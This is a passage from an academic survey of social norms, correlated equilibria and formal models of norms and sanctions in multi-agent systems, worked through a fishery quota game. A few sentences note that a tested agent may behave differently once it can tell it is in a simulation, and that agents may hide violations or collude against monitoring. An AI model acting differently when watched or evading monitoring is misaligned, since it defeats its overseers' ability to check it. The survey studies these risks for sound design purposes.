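Against a farmer who follows the rule, always using the land averages 1, because it leads to a fight half the time. Always leaving the land also averages 1, while following the rule averages 1.5. The rule does not have to be fair to be stable. A farmer who arrives first only one time in ten still averages 1.1 by following it, which is more than either alternative gives.

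Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The players condition their actions on a signal from outside the original game, such as order of arrival or the colour of a traffic light. No player gains by departing from the action the signal assigns it, as long as the others follow theirs. Guala and Hindriks, in *A Unified Social Ontology*, define it equivalently as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that includes the strategies conditioned on the signal.

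That definition greatly weakens an objection from Binmore (2015). His short commentary on the theory, *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, argues that Lewis's equilibrium theory is fundamental and that the orthodox Nash equilibrium is still the right notion for it. In the table with three strategies, "first come" against "first come" is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Whether to call it "Nash" or "correlated" depends on whether one counts the signal as part of the game.

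Binmore, Hindriks and Guala all face the harder problem of saying which signals belong in the larger game. The farmers could take turns by the day of the week or by the weather, and each scheme would produce a different larger game. Guala and Hindriks describe two peoples who graze cattle on opposite banks of a river. When the river dries up, they keep treating its bed as the border because that is where the border has always been. History makes one signal stand out, and this fact has to come from outside game theory.

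### The choreographer

The economist Herbert Gintis had already based a theory of norms on correlated equilibrium. *Social norms as choreography* (Gintis, 2010) compares a norm to a choreographer who observes some state of the world and directs each player to an action. The choreographer can be a device, such as the traffic lights at a crossing. Engineers can lengthen the green phase for the busier road, which produces traffic patterns that drivers could not reach without the lights.

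A choreographer can sometimes achieve more by instructing each player privately. Suppose the fishery charges a fee of 1.5 for landing more than the quota. The payoffs are then the same as with an expected fine of 1.5: 3 each if both boats keep to the quota, 3.5 for a boat that exceeds it alone and 0 for the other, and −0.5 each if both exceed it. If the harbour publicly announces whose turn it is to exceed the quota, the boats average 1.75. Suppose instead that each season it chooses at random, with equal probability, among three plans: both boats keep to the quota, only A exceeds it, or only B does. The harbour tells each boat only its own part.

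A boat told to overuse can infer that the other will restrain, so it prefers to obey and get 3.5 rather than 3. A boat told to restrain considers the other equally likely to restrain or overuse. It expects (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 from restraint and (3.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1.5 from overuse, so it gains nothing by disobeying. (It would strictly prefer to obey if mutual restraint were chosen slightly less often.) Each boat averages 6.5/3, or about 2.17, which is more than with the public announcement.

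No signal could do this in the original quota game, where overuse is the dominant strategy. A choreographer can coordinate agents only if something else has already made restraint worth choosing at least some of the time.

Gintis prefers correlated equilibrium partly because rational agents need to know so much about each other to reach a Nash equilibrium. Aumann proved that they reach a correlated equilibrium under a simpler condition: each agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, and all their beliefs derive from a common prior, the same probabilities before anyone receives private information. Gintis attributes people's common prior to their shared culture, which artificial agents from different companies may lack.

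The choreographer may also lack information that the players have. If the harbour's program doesn't know that boat B has a buyer offering double for fish today, B will profit by ignoring an instruction to restrain. Gintis argues that a norm then works only if agents are disposed to follow it even when they would do somewhat better by breaking it. He thinks this is why people associate norms with morality and honesty. This is a substantial concession, because an equilibrium among agents that care only about their own material payoffs then can't sustain the norm by itself.

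### Whether agents have to know the rule

Butterflies can play correlated equilibria too. When a male speckled wood butterfly enters a patch of sunlight that another male already occupies, the two skirmish briefly and the occupant nearly always wins. This is the same first-come rule that the farmers follow. Hindriks and Guala deny that it is an institution for the butterflies because they cannot play any other equilibrium, whereas people can represent a signal in symbols, consider a different one and change their rule.

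They therefore add representation as a final condition and define institutions as "rules-in-equilibrium". An observer sees the institution as a regularity in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. A participant sees the same strategy as a rule that guides action: "use the land if you came first; otherwise leave it." The rule can help bring about the equilibrium it describes.

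Sugden's 2015 reply, *On 'common-sense ontology'*, rejects this condition. It argues that people and other animals can learn a convention by trial and error, repeating whatever has worked in similar situations, without representing it in words. If the same process explains how possessors keep what they hold, in people and in other animals alike, Sugden sees no reason for social scientists to separate the cases merely because ordinary language does. This objection matters for artificial agents because programs that learn from rewards may end up taking turns at a charging point although nothing inside them corresponds to the sentence "take turns". Sugden's theory covers such programs, while Hindriks and Guala's excludes them, as it does butterflies.

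Masahiko Aoki, an economist who largely supported the unified theory, puts more weight on representation. His *Why is the equilibrium notion essential for a unified institutional theory?* (2015) describes institutions as linguistic representations that summarise how people play in equilibrium, so that individuals can adopt the summary as a shared belief. The abstract of his earlier *Institutions as cognitive media between strategic interactions and individual beliefs* calls them "societal artifacts". For example, a public register of fishing customs would save each crew from having to work out the customs from every other boat's catches.

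Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, objects to including equilibrium in the definition of an institution. A bird sitting on a branch is still a bird, and a firm does not cease to exist when its workers are on holiday. An institution can likewise survive an interruption in the behaviour it usually produces. Markets were still markets when the crashes of 1929 and 2008 threw them far out of equilibrium. Hodgson would define institutions as systems of rules in actual or potential use, and bring in equilibrium to explain how they work. This approach is sensible because it excludes the trouser ban and lets an investigator say that a fishery's quota system is failing without saying that it has vanished.

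### Rights and names

Searle's theory defines institutions by constitutive rules ("X counts as Y in context C"). Hindriks and Guala claim that such rules are ordinary rules of conduct with names added. They start with the rule "whoever occupies land first has the right to its exclusive use". Introducing the word "property" splits this rule into two: land is the property of the person who first occupies it, and the owner of property has the right to its exclusive use. Together they permit and forbid exactly what the original did. People could therefore do without the word, but it saves effort because "this is my land" conveys both how the speaker got the land and what the speaker may do with it.

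Searle replied that this account introduces the right without explaining it. The farmers' strategies were instructions to use the land or leave it, and an instruction is not a right. Someone who owns a field may leave it fallow, but a farmer who came first and doesn't use the land has departed from the equilibrium. Searle also argued that a promise binds the person who made it even if most people break theirs, whereas a person's only reason to drive on the right side of the road may be that everyone else does. Searle held that constitutive rules, unlike strategies or equilibria, can create these rights and obligations, which give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want.

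Searle is correct about the derivation. Hindriks and Guala eliminate the word "property", but their resulting sentence still contains the word "right". In their reply to critics, *Understanding institutions* (2015), they say that a satisfactory account must be compatible with different theories of how people override selfish desires, which leaves the source of obligation for another theory to explain.

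Searle's account also has a gap. Searle agrees that promising would disappear if everybody broke every promise, so the practice depends on what people do, even if each promise is binding regardless. A port can declare that only the reading on its scale counts as the official catch, but this will have little effect if crews land their fish elsewhere and inspectors don't care.

### Measuring the gap between rule and behaviour

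The unified theory has trouble explaining speed limits, an example that helped to motivate it. If institutions are rules in equilibrium, the institution must be the limit that drivers actually follow, something like 75 mph, and a 65 mph limit that they routinely break cannot be an institution. Hindriks (2021), in *Institutions and their strength*, therefore allows a rule to differ from the equilibrium.

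On this revised theory, a norm exists in a group if a substantial number of members expect others to believe in it. It governs a practice if it makes members more inclined to comply, even if they still don't comply. The trouser ban fails the first test, assuming hardly anyone in 2010 thought others believed in it. The speed limit passes both tests, and is a weak institution, if drivers would go even faster without it. A fishing quota is also a weak institution if every boat exceeds it but catches less than it would without the quota.

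For social dilemmas, Hindriks measures a norm's strength as a ratio. The numerator is the weight that agents give the norm, which is their direct motivation to follow it plus their expected loss from sanctions. The denominator is the gain from defecting while the others cooperate, plus a tiny amount to break the tie. Suppose that cheating in an exam is worth 20 to a student and honesty 10, so the gain is 10. If students give a weight of 4 to the sanctions and 2 to the honour code itself, the total is 6 and the code's strength is 0.6, so cheating will be widespread. At another university, where the sanctions also have a weight of 4 but the code itself has a weight of 8, the total is 12 and the strength is 1.2.

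In the quota game, a boat gains an extra 2 by overusing against a boat that restrains itself. If breaking the rule carries an internal cost of 0.5 and an expected fine of 1, the quota has a weight of 1.5. Its strength is the ratio of that weight to the gain of 2, or about 0.75. This ratio is a poor guide to how many boats will comply, because compliance also depends on the extra 1 that a boat gains by overusing against another that overuses too, which the ratio leaves out. As with the fines, each boat may restrain itself half the time at a weight of 1.5 but never does so at 0.8.

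The measure is more useful above 1. Hindriks distinguishes an effective institution, where agents only just comply, from a strong one, where they would still comply under greater pressure. Suppose two fleets have perfect records, but one gives the quota a weight of 2.1 and the other a weight of 4. If higher fish prices raise the gain from overuse from 2 to 3, only the second fleet will still comply in full.

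Coordination problems need a different measure, since agents already want to match each other and mainly lack information. A convention's strength is the share of others whom an agent expects to conform, divided by the share at which it would switch to the alternative. If skippers gain equally from all keeping right or all keeping left in a channel, they switch at one half, so if they expect 90% to keep right, the convention has a strength of 1.8. When Sweden moved from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, nearly everyone changed over within a day, after the authorities ran an information campaign that changed what drivers expected of each other. Such a campaign would do little for the quota, because a skipper who learns that others will comply still gains by exceeding it.

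### What to check in an agent system

Developers who check only the text of their rules are treating norms as mechanisms. This is reasonable where software executes the text, as it does for messages in an electronic institution. Checking the text can reveal contradictions and missing definitions, such as a quota that doesn't define a landed fish, but it can't show whether people follow the rules. It would have found nothing wrong with the French ban on women wearing trousers, which remained on the books long after people stopped obeying it.

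Checking behaviour alone has the opposite weakness, because it does not show why agents comply. The three boats that each landed 18 tonnes did so for different reasons, and a fourth might have learned by trial and error that 18 tonnes brings no fine, without ever reading the limit. A developer can find out which agents respond to the rule itself by lowering the limit in a simulation and seeing whose catches fall at once.

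A developer can also use simulation to help estimate a quota's strength, by raising the profit from overuse until the agent breaks the quota. If the agent does so at an extra profit of about 3, it gives the quota a weight of about 3. In a fishery where overuse earns an extra 2, the quota then has a strength of about 1.5. Varying the fine separately would show how much of the weight comes from sanctions. These estimates depend on how closely the simulation matches the real fishery, and an agent that can tell it is in a simulation may act differently at sea.

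Whether behaviour matches the written rules matters most in open systems, because a newcomer may know only the written rules. In a fishery with a written limit of 20 and a customary limit of 25, an agent that follows the written limit will catch less than everyone else, while one that copies the other boats may have no defence if an inspector enforces the written limit. The operator can remove the mismatch by increasing enforcement until the boats land 20, or by raising the written limit to 25 if the stock can bear it. Raising the limit is safe only if the boats don't then start exceeding 25.

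## Formal models that combine norms with games

A designer can use deontic logic to state a fishing quota and a payoff table to work out whether a crew gains by keeping to it. From the 1990s onwards, computer scientists built models that combine the two, so that a program can check whether a set of norms would work among agents with given aims, or search for a set that would. The first models assumed that agents obey the norms. Researchers then let agents choose whether to comply, made punishment a choice as well, and eventually let both the agents and the regulator learn.

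### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts from a plan to put about a hundred mobile robots in a Stanford building, with department members programming their own robots. No single programmer could plan all the robots' movements, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might spend nearly all their time negotiating. A social law reduces the need for both central planning and negotiation by ruling out some actions in advance.

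A law that prevents collisions can still be inefficient. On a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, one law makes every robot move constantly along a single snaking path through all the squares. The robots never collide, but reaching a neighbouring square may require a tour of the whole grid, which takes on the order of *n*² steps. A second law lays a coarse network of one-way lanes over the grid, with priority rules at the junctions and waiting rules inside each block. If the robots can sense adjacent squares and are few relative to the size of the grid, a trip of length *n* takes roughly 3*n* steps, and robots can still plan their own routes.

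In the general model, a constraint is a pair (*a*, φ), which forbids action *a* in every state where the statement φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. The fishery's law might contain the pair (fish, "this boat already has 20 tonnes"). The designer also lists the focal states, the states that agents may need to reach or start from. A law is *useful* if, for any two focal states, an agent has a lawful plan that is certain to take it from the first to the second, whatever the other agents lawfully do.

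Suppose the focal states are being in harbour with an empty hold and being in harbour with 18 tonnes of fish. A ban on all fishing is not useful, because no lawful plan leads from the first state to the second. Having no law fails too, because the other boats may already have caught all the fish. Stricter laws make the other agents more predictable but leave each agent with fewer actions, and a useful law has to balance the two.

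Finding a useful law is NP-complete. A program can check a proposed law in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states), but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one. Such a method would also solve many other hard problems in polynomial time. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove this by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a search for a law. The puzzle is to choose which variables are true so that every clause in a list is true, where a typical clause is "*x* or *y* or not-*z*". In the translation, an agent must get past one step for each clause, using an action that corresponds to one of the clause's terms. The action for *x* works only if the law forbids the action for not-*x*, so a law that lets the agent past every step gives a solution to the puzzle.

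The result is less of an obstacle because a designer computes the law only once, before the system starts. The problem also becomes solvable in polynomial time if an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component.

A limit of 20 tonnes could pass this test even though each boat in the quota game gains 2 by breaking it. Tennenholtz (1998) concedes that some laws "might be considered irrational" when different designers build the agents, and that the theory had neglected the stability of its laws.

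### Compliance as a choice

Nine years later, *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) treated obedience as something to explain rather than assume. Its model takes three inputs. The first is a map of the system's possible states and the transitions between them, with each transition labelled by the agent that causes it. The second is a normative system, a set of forbidden transitions that leaves at least one lawful way out of every state. The third is a ranked list of goals for each agent, written in a temporal logic that can express statements such as "in every possible future, I eventually get the resource". An agent's utility is the rank of the highest goal that the system guarantees.

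Each agent decides whether to comply before entering the system. The model then deletes the forbidden transitions of agents that comply, keeps those of defectors, and recalculates every agent's utility.

In the paper's example, two agents want a resource that only one can hold at a time. The holder can keep it or hand it over, and each agent wants it as often and for as long as possible. With no norm, both have a utility of 4. A norm that forbids keeping the resource raises this to 6 each if both comply. If only one complies, it stays at 4 and the defector gets 7. The gains over having no norm are:

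| | Comply | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

The numbers only rank outcomes for each agent, so they can't be added up or compared between agents, but they are enough for two tests. A normative system is *individually rational* if every agent is better off when all comply than with no norm. It is a *Nash implementation* if universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium. The hand-over norm passes the first test but fails the second, because an agent that defects while the other complies gets 3 instead of 2. The fishing quota has the same problem.

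This system has nine possible sets of prohibitions, including the empty one, and the paper lists the utilities for all of them. Only the hand-over norm benefits both agents, and it is not a Nash implementation, so no norm here passes both tests. Some norms that pass the second test are very bad. A ban on ever handing the resource over, for example, cuts both agents' utilities from 4 to 0, since neither can be sure of ever getting the resource. It is still a Nash implementation, because an agent that breaks the ban alone gives up the resource and never gets it back, so a designer who looked only for stable norms might choose it.

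A program can quickly check whether a given normative system is a Nash implementation by comparing, for each agent, the utility of complying with the utility of being the only defector. Finding a Nash implementation is NP-complete, even with two agents.

The form of an agent's goals also affects whether a new norm can help or harm it. A norm that everybody follows rules out some possible futures and adds none. It therefore can't harm an agent whose goals are about all possible futures, such as "no future contains a collision", and can't help an agent whose goals are about what remains possible, such as "I could still land 30 tonnes".

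The equilibrium test considers only one defector at a time and assumes that agents choose rationally. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, assume that some members of any real system may not comply.

### Choosing norms and sanctions together

In a normative system game, breaking a norm carries no penalty. A designer can add a penalty or make the violation impossible. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre treat this choice as part of the single problem of getting agents to comply with the norms the designer has specified.

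*Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) treats norms and sanctions as a mechanism, as Hurwicz treated economic institutions. Its model starts with a concurrent game structure, in which all agents act at the same time and their combined actions determine the next state. The model adds norms and sanctions to this structure and represents each agent's preferences as statements about how events unfold over time, such as "I land fish again and again". A program can then check whether, in Nash equilibrium, a given set of norms and sanctions produces the behaviour the designer wants, and whether any set would.

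Both questions are hard, with complexity results at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes with NP on its first level. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether something exists that passes an easy check. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every", as in "Is there a sanction such that, for every plan a boat might adopt, …?" Bulling and Dastani point out that related problems are about as complex. They also provide a programming language for writing such environments, so that a designer can analyse the same norms that will apply to the agents when the system runs.

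A designer also has to decide whether one good equilibrium is enough or whether every equilibrium must be good. If both boats respect the quota in Bicchieri's sense, with a sensitivity *k* of 1, mutual restraint is an equilibrium without any fine, so a designer who needs only one good equilibrium doesn't need a fine. But mutual overuse is also an equilibrium. To eliminate it, the designer must make restraint the better reply even to overuse. Against a boat that overuses, a restrained boat gets −3 and a boat that also overuses gets 1 minus the expected fine, so the expected fine must exceed 4. For two selfish boats, an expected fine above 2 is enough. Norm-sensitive boats need the larger fine because being cheated further reduces their utility from restraint.

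*Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* uses norms either to create an equilibrium with the desired behaviour or to rule out equilibria without it, and studies how to do so at the lowest cost. A restriction may incur a cost once, when the designer introduces it, or every time it applies. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) uses payments to the agents for the same two purposes.

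### Violation games

A fine written into a game structure takes effect whenever the specified violation occurs. But in a real harbour, somebody has to decide that a catch broke the quota and then make the effort to collect the fine. Boella and van der Torre include these decisions in the game. In their violation games, an agent treats the normative system as another player with its own beliefs, desires and goals, and predicts how it will respond. This attribution is a device that lets the agent reason about the authorities in the same way as about any other agent.

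On this account, a boat is obliged to restrain itself if the authority wants it to, would count overuse as a violation and would sanction the violation, and if the boat dislikes the sanction. A boat may therefore break the quota because the fine is too small, or because it expects the authority not to count the overuse as a violation or not to sanction it.

The quota game becomes a violation game if the harbour authority moves after the boats. Suppose that a fine costs a boat 4. Establishing a violation costs the authority 0.5, for weighing the catch and holding a hearing, and collecting the fine costs it another 1. The authority values punishing an offender at 2. If a boat overuses, the authority gets:

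- 0 from ignoring it;
- −0.5 from recording a violation and doing nothing more;
- 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 from recording the violation and collecting the fine.

It will therefore collect the fine. A boat that anticipates this expects 5 − 4 = 1 from overuse and 3 from restraint if the other boat restrains itself. It expects 1 − 4 = −3 from overuse and 0 from restraint if the other boat overuses. Restraint is better in both cases, so both boats restrain themselves and the authority never has to act.

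If the cost of collection rises from 1 to 2, punishing an offender leaves the authority with −0.5, so it ignores overuse. Both boats foresee this and overuse. Raising the fine to 100 would make no difference, because the boats know that nobody will collect it.

Agents can also influence the authority's decision. Suppose collection again costs 1, but a boat can spend 0.3 to hide part of its catch, which raises the cost of establishing a violation to 1.2. The authority would then lose 0.2 by punishing the boat (2 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.2), so it lets the boat go. If the boat's partner shows restraint, the boat keeps 4.7, more than the 3 it would get by showing restraint too.

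A boat that isn't sure of the authority's costs can assign a probability *r* to being fined. The expected fine must still exceed 2, so with a fine of 4, *r* must exceed one half. The boat arrives at *r* by predicting whether the authority will find it worthwhile to impose the fine. The model still takes as given the value the authority places on punishing a violation. If that value were 1 instead of 2, the quota would fail.

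### Norms that survive competition

Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, use a simulation to find norms that agents will adopt without punishment. A program monitors simulated cars at a crossroads. When two cars collide, it records the situation just before the collision as a game and creates a norm for each possible combination of prohibitions. Two cars meeting at a junction have four possible norms: neither has to give way, the left car does, the right car does, or both do. The program assigns each norm to a quarter of the cars and tracks the results. A car scores 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for driving on safely.

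Norms with above-average scores then spread. A norm's share of the population changes by its old share multiplied by the difference between its score and the average. Suppose half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. After enough encounters, never giving way scores 0.25 and giving way to the right scores 0.6, so the average is 0.425. The share of cars that give way to the right rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.425), or just under 59%.

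A norm is evolutionarily stable if no agent would do better with another norm once nearly all agents have adopted it. Giving way to the right is stable in this sense because the left car gets 0.7 by stopping and would crash if it drove on, while the right car gets 1 by driving on and would get only 0.7 by stopping.

Morales and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, which took an average of 54 rounds to settle. The program found 64 distinct situations. In those where one car had to stop, the cars settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51%, as one would expect if the choice is arbitrary. When a car had to choose between keeping a safe distance and following closely, the "stop" norm won in 90% of cases, and in the rest the cars took the risk. (One of the paper's tables has these two figures the other way round, but the reported collision rates fit the text.)

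The outcome depended on the score for stopping safely. When stopping scored no better than crashing, the cars settled on never giving way and avoided no collisions. When it scored as much as driving on, they all gave way to each other forever and none of them moved.

To test stability, the researchers ran 100 more simulations in which they started every car with one of the winning sets of norms and kept adding cars with random alternatives. The original set won every time. This may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the printed formula for a norm's score includes the norm's own frequency. Under that formula, a norm held by 1% of cars would score about a hundredth of what it would score if 99% held it, even if it served each driver equally well. If the simulations used the formula as printed, the random alternatives had little chance of displacing the original set.

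Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't produce a norm for a goal the agents don't share, because it finds norms that serve the agents' own aims. If half the boats in the quota game began with a norm of restraint, that norm would soon disappear, because overuse earns more. Morales and colleagues propose adding sanctions for such cases. The cars in their study always follow their current norm, though they can exchange it for another. Because they can't keep a norm and break it, these "norms" are closer to a game theorist's strategies than to the norms of Castelfranchi or Boella and van der Torre.

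### A regulator that learns

A norm-enhanced Markov game includes sanctions that nobody has to calculate beforehand. A Markov game is a game played over many steps, in which the players' actions determine both their rewards and the next state. Cheang, José and Sichman, in *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, add a norm and a regulator to this game. The current norm is part of the state and visible to all players, and the regulator can change only the norm. The players learn by trial and error to increase their own rewards, and the regulator learns in the same way to increase the sum of those rewards.

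In the experiments, five players take turns drawing up to 1,500 units each from a shared stock. After every round of five turns, a stock of *R* units grows by 0.3*R*(1 − *R*/50,000). Growth peaks at 3,750 units per round, or 750 per player, when the stock is at 25,000. If all the players take the maximum, they use 7,500 units per round, twice the peak growth, and would empty a stock of 20,000 within four rounds. The regulator sees how much is left and how recent growth compares with consumption. It then adjusts a limit on consumption and a multiplier that determines the size of the penalty for exceeding it.

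Cheang and colleagues ran each version ten times. They first varied how often the regulator could act. When it acted every 50 turns, total consumption reached about 600,000 units in an episode of at most 1,000 turns. A stock held at 25,000 throughout would have supplied about 750,000. Consumption later fell by about a third, and the researchers conjecture that unstable training was the cause. When the regulator acted every 500 turns, it had at most two chances per episode, and players never reached the consumption levels seen with intervals of 50 or 100 turns.

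They then fixed the multiplier and let the regulator set only the limit. Multipliers of 2 and 3 led to higher consumption over an episode than 0.5 and 1, probably because the players got a clearer signal to stay within the limit and so preserved the stock. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier as well brought no noticeable gain. They didn't test multipliers above 3, so the results don't show where harsher punishment stops helping.

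All five players also shared one learned policy, so what one learned changed how they all behaved. Agents from different owners would learn separately, and one might discover its own way around the limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a regulator can learn a workable limit than that it could govern an open system.

### Preferences and monitoring

With these models, a program can calculate whether agents will comply. Most of them require information about what the agents want. Ågotnes and colleagues require a ranked list of goals for each agent, and Bulling and Dastani require a logical formula. In an open system, an agent's owner may refuse to provide this information or may provide false information.

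A small error in estimating payoffs can leave a fine too low to deter overuse. Suppose the harbour believes that overuse against a restrained partner is worth 5 to either boat, and sets an expected fine of 2.5. By its calculation, both boats will restrain themselves. But boat A has a buyer who makes such a catch worth 6, so A overuses and gets 3.5 after the expected fine. The harbour was right about B's payoffs, so B still does best to restrain itself, and gets 0.

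The learning regulator avoids this problem because it observes only the stock and the total rewards. However, it needs thousands of practice episodes in which the stock can run out and be reset, which isn't possible in a real fishery. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) take an intermediate approach in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*. They revise norms and sanctions while the system runs, using information about the agents' preferences to guide the changes. Their mechanisms converged faster than methods that lacked this information.

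Accurate monitoring is an equally strong assumption. In the traffic simulation, the program detects every collision, and in the Markov game the environment records exactly how much each player took. Violation games allow for doubt about whether the authority will act, but somebody still has to supply the evidence. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) designs incentives for the agents to monitor each other, borrowing from systems that run on their own token currency. Such schemes have to withstand agreements between agents not to report each other's violations. If only two boats fish a stock, they would gain nothing from such an agreement, since they would end up with 1 each instead of 3. But two boats in a large fleet could benefit considerably, because the other boats would bear most of the loss.

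## Whether incentives are enough to secure obedience

If the boats in a fleet agree not to report each other, the harbour can no longer fine anyone, so boats that complied only to avoid a fine will overfish, while obedient ones may not. Researchers disagree about whether obedience is a separate motive. Some hold that every motive for complying, including guilt, belongs in the agent's utility function alongside the fine. Others hold that obedience doesn't depend on what the agent gets out of it. If the second group is right, a designer can't always secure obedience by adjusting penalties, and may sometimes weaken it.

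### Whether duty fits into a utility function

The sociologist Opp, in *Norms and Rationality*, calls these positions the incentives thesis and the autonomy thesis, and defends the first. In Opp's deliberately broad version of rational choice theory, an agent's preferences may be selfish or altruistic, its beliefs may be false, and it need not calculate. An agent has internalised a norm if following it is one of the agent's goals. Breaking the norm then gives the agent a bad conscience, which counts against the act just as a fine does. The internal cost *d* in the quota game with a fine is a simple version of this idea.

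The social theorist Jon Elster objects that rational action is always aimed at an outcome ("if you want Y, do X"), while a norm in its simplest form is just "do X". Opp replies that Elster considers only external outcomes, such as a waiter's reaction to a tip, and ignores how the customer would feel after not tipping. Elster also grants that someone torn between a norm and self-interest may compromise. A driver who is late for an appointment and goes slightly over the speed limit seems to be weighing the norm against self-interest.

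Like Binmore's theory, a theory this broad is very hard to refute. Opp answers, rightly, that researchers must measure motives independently of the behaviour they want to explain. This is easy to do for a program whose designer set the value of *d*, but hard for a language model.

In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, the philosopher Anderson (2000) compares reason to a judge who decides which set of priorities has authority over a question, not to a scale on which duties and interests are weighed. A member of Congress who would get rich from a spending bill can't offer that as a reason for Congress to pass it. Similarly, a boat that accepts the fishery's authority over catches would not count its own profit, however large, as a reason to exceed the quota.

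Suppose one skipper feels an internal penalty *d* of 10 for exceeding the quota, and another obeys the quota because the fishery set it. Both comply when overfishing brings an extra 2. If a shortage raises the gain to 12, the first overfishes and the second does not. But a theorist could give the second skipper a *d* of 1,000 and reproduce the same behaviour at any likely price. Showing that duty can be written as a utility therefore settles little. It is more useful to ask how compliance changes when the profit, the risk of a fine or the authority behind the rule changes.

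### Why anyone imposes sanctions

Anderson argues that sanctions can't be the basic reason why people follow norms. One reason is that punishing others burdens the punisher, the problem that Ullmann-Margalit's account faced. Another is that people rarely punish those who fail to punish. Some norms even forbid enforcement. For example, it is rude to point out rudeness, and people look down on tattling even when they want the rule enforced. Among Swiss taxpayers, neither the chance of detection nor the size of the penalty predicts how much tax they evade.

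If opinions about a norm had no influence on behaviour, a norm that everyone thought harmful could last forever, because everyone would punish anyone who broke it. Something like this can happen while people misjudge each other's opinions, which is how the economist Timur Kuran explains the survival of Eastern Europe's communist regimes. Once it became common knowledge that hardly anyone still believed in communism, the regimes collapsed.

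People can avoid the burden of punishing by relying on disapproval, which they feel without deciding to. Sugden gives the example of a passenger on a crowded train who doesn't take the seat of someone who has gone to the toilet, because the whole carriage would resent it. Anderson replies that if passengers feel resentment on a stranger's behalf, the one tempted by the seat presumably has the same feelings and would reproach himself. Whatever moves people to enforce a norm can therefore also move them to follow it. Sanctions are still useful for restraining people who don't accept the norm and for reassuring those who will cooperate only if others do.

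This argument works well for people who share moral feelings, but it doesn't carry over directly to software. A harbour could run an inspection program that fines every boat that exceeds a 20-tonne quota. The boats would then comply even though neither they nor the program accepted the quota. Someone has to care enough about the quota to build the program and keep it running, but that can be the boats' owners or a government.

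### Fines that reduce compliance

In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published a study of late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the other four centres, which never had a fine.

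The formula for the quota game with a fine can't produce the day-care result as it stands, because it adds the expected fine *pF* to the internal cost *d*, so a fine can only discourage overuse. To produce that result, the fine has to change *d*. Suppose a boat with a *d* of 2.5 keeps to its quota without any fine, because it gains at most 2 from overuse. The fishery introduces an expected fine of 0.5, the boat comes to see overuse as something it can pay for, and *d* falls to 0.4. The total cost of breaking the rule is now 0.9, which is less than the gain of at least 1, so the boat overuses whatever the other boat does. If the fishery then abolishes the fine and *d* stays at 0.4, the boat has even less reason to restrain itself.

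Gneezy and Rustichini discuss this kind of explanation, in which a fine turns an imposition on the teachers into a service with a price. They also discuss another, in which parents didn't know before the fine what would happen if they were often late. Some may have feared that the centre would expel their child, and a small fine suggested that nothing worse was coming. If so, the parents were responding to incentives all along. The study therefore refutes the assumption that a fine leaves an agent's other reasons for complying unchanged, but it doesn't refute the incentives thesis or show that a large fine would have failed.

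A reward can have the same effect as a fine. Anderson discusses a Swiss town where residents became *less* willing to accept a nuclear waste facility when they were offered compensation. The economist Bruno Frey thinks the offer reduced their sense of control and hurt their self-esteem. Anderson thinks it changed the question. Without an offer, the government was addressing them as citizens of a country that had to put its waste somewhere, but when it offered compensation, it was treating a town free of waste as their property and asking for their price.

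A program that learns only from its payoffs has no sense of duty for a fine to displace, so neither Frey's explanation nor Anderson's could apply to it. Language models are harder to judge, because they may have learned the human response from their training text or may respond differently. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) warns against carrying over assumptions from experiments on people, because it isn't clear what models "want". Experimenters usually pay human subjects, but a model can't receive money and might not care about it.

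Models respond to some incentives. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, models that withheld free help despite being told to cooperate began to give it when a tiny incentive made helping useful to them. This result doesn't show what they would do after the incentive ended, which is when the day-care parents' behaviour was most striking. An experimenter could find out by giving an agent a quota, adding a small fine, and then removing the fine. The agent would need to remember the earlier seasons, since a model that starts each season afresh can't be influenced by a fine that no longer exists.

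### Compliance when punishment is uncertain

In 2001, Castelfranchi and the cognitive scientist Rosaria Conte predicted how agents that comply because of incentives and agents that follow norms for their own sake would behave if punishment became uncertain. They expected violations to spread quickly among the incentive-driven agents, and compliance to decline fast or even collapse. They expected the norm-followers' compliance to fluctuate or, at worst, decline gradually.

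The quota game shows how a collapse could happen. Suppose the fine is 8 and the boats think the harbour catches three offenders in ten. The expected fine is 2.4, which is more than the gain of 2, so they comply. Then one boat sees several others overfish without being caught, and lowers its estimate to one in ten. Its expected fine is now 0.8, so it overfishes too. If it isn't caught, other boats have reason to lower their estimates. A boat with an internal cost of 2.5 would keep to the quota throughout, because that cost exceeds the gain whatever the boat thinks its chance of being caught is.

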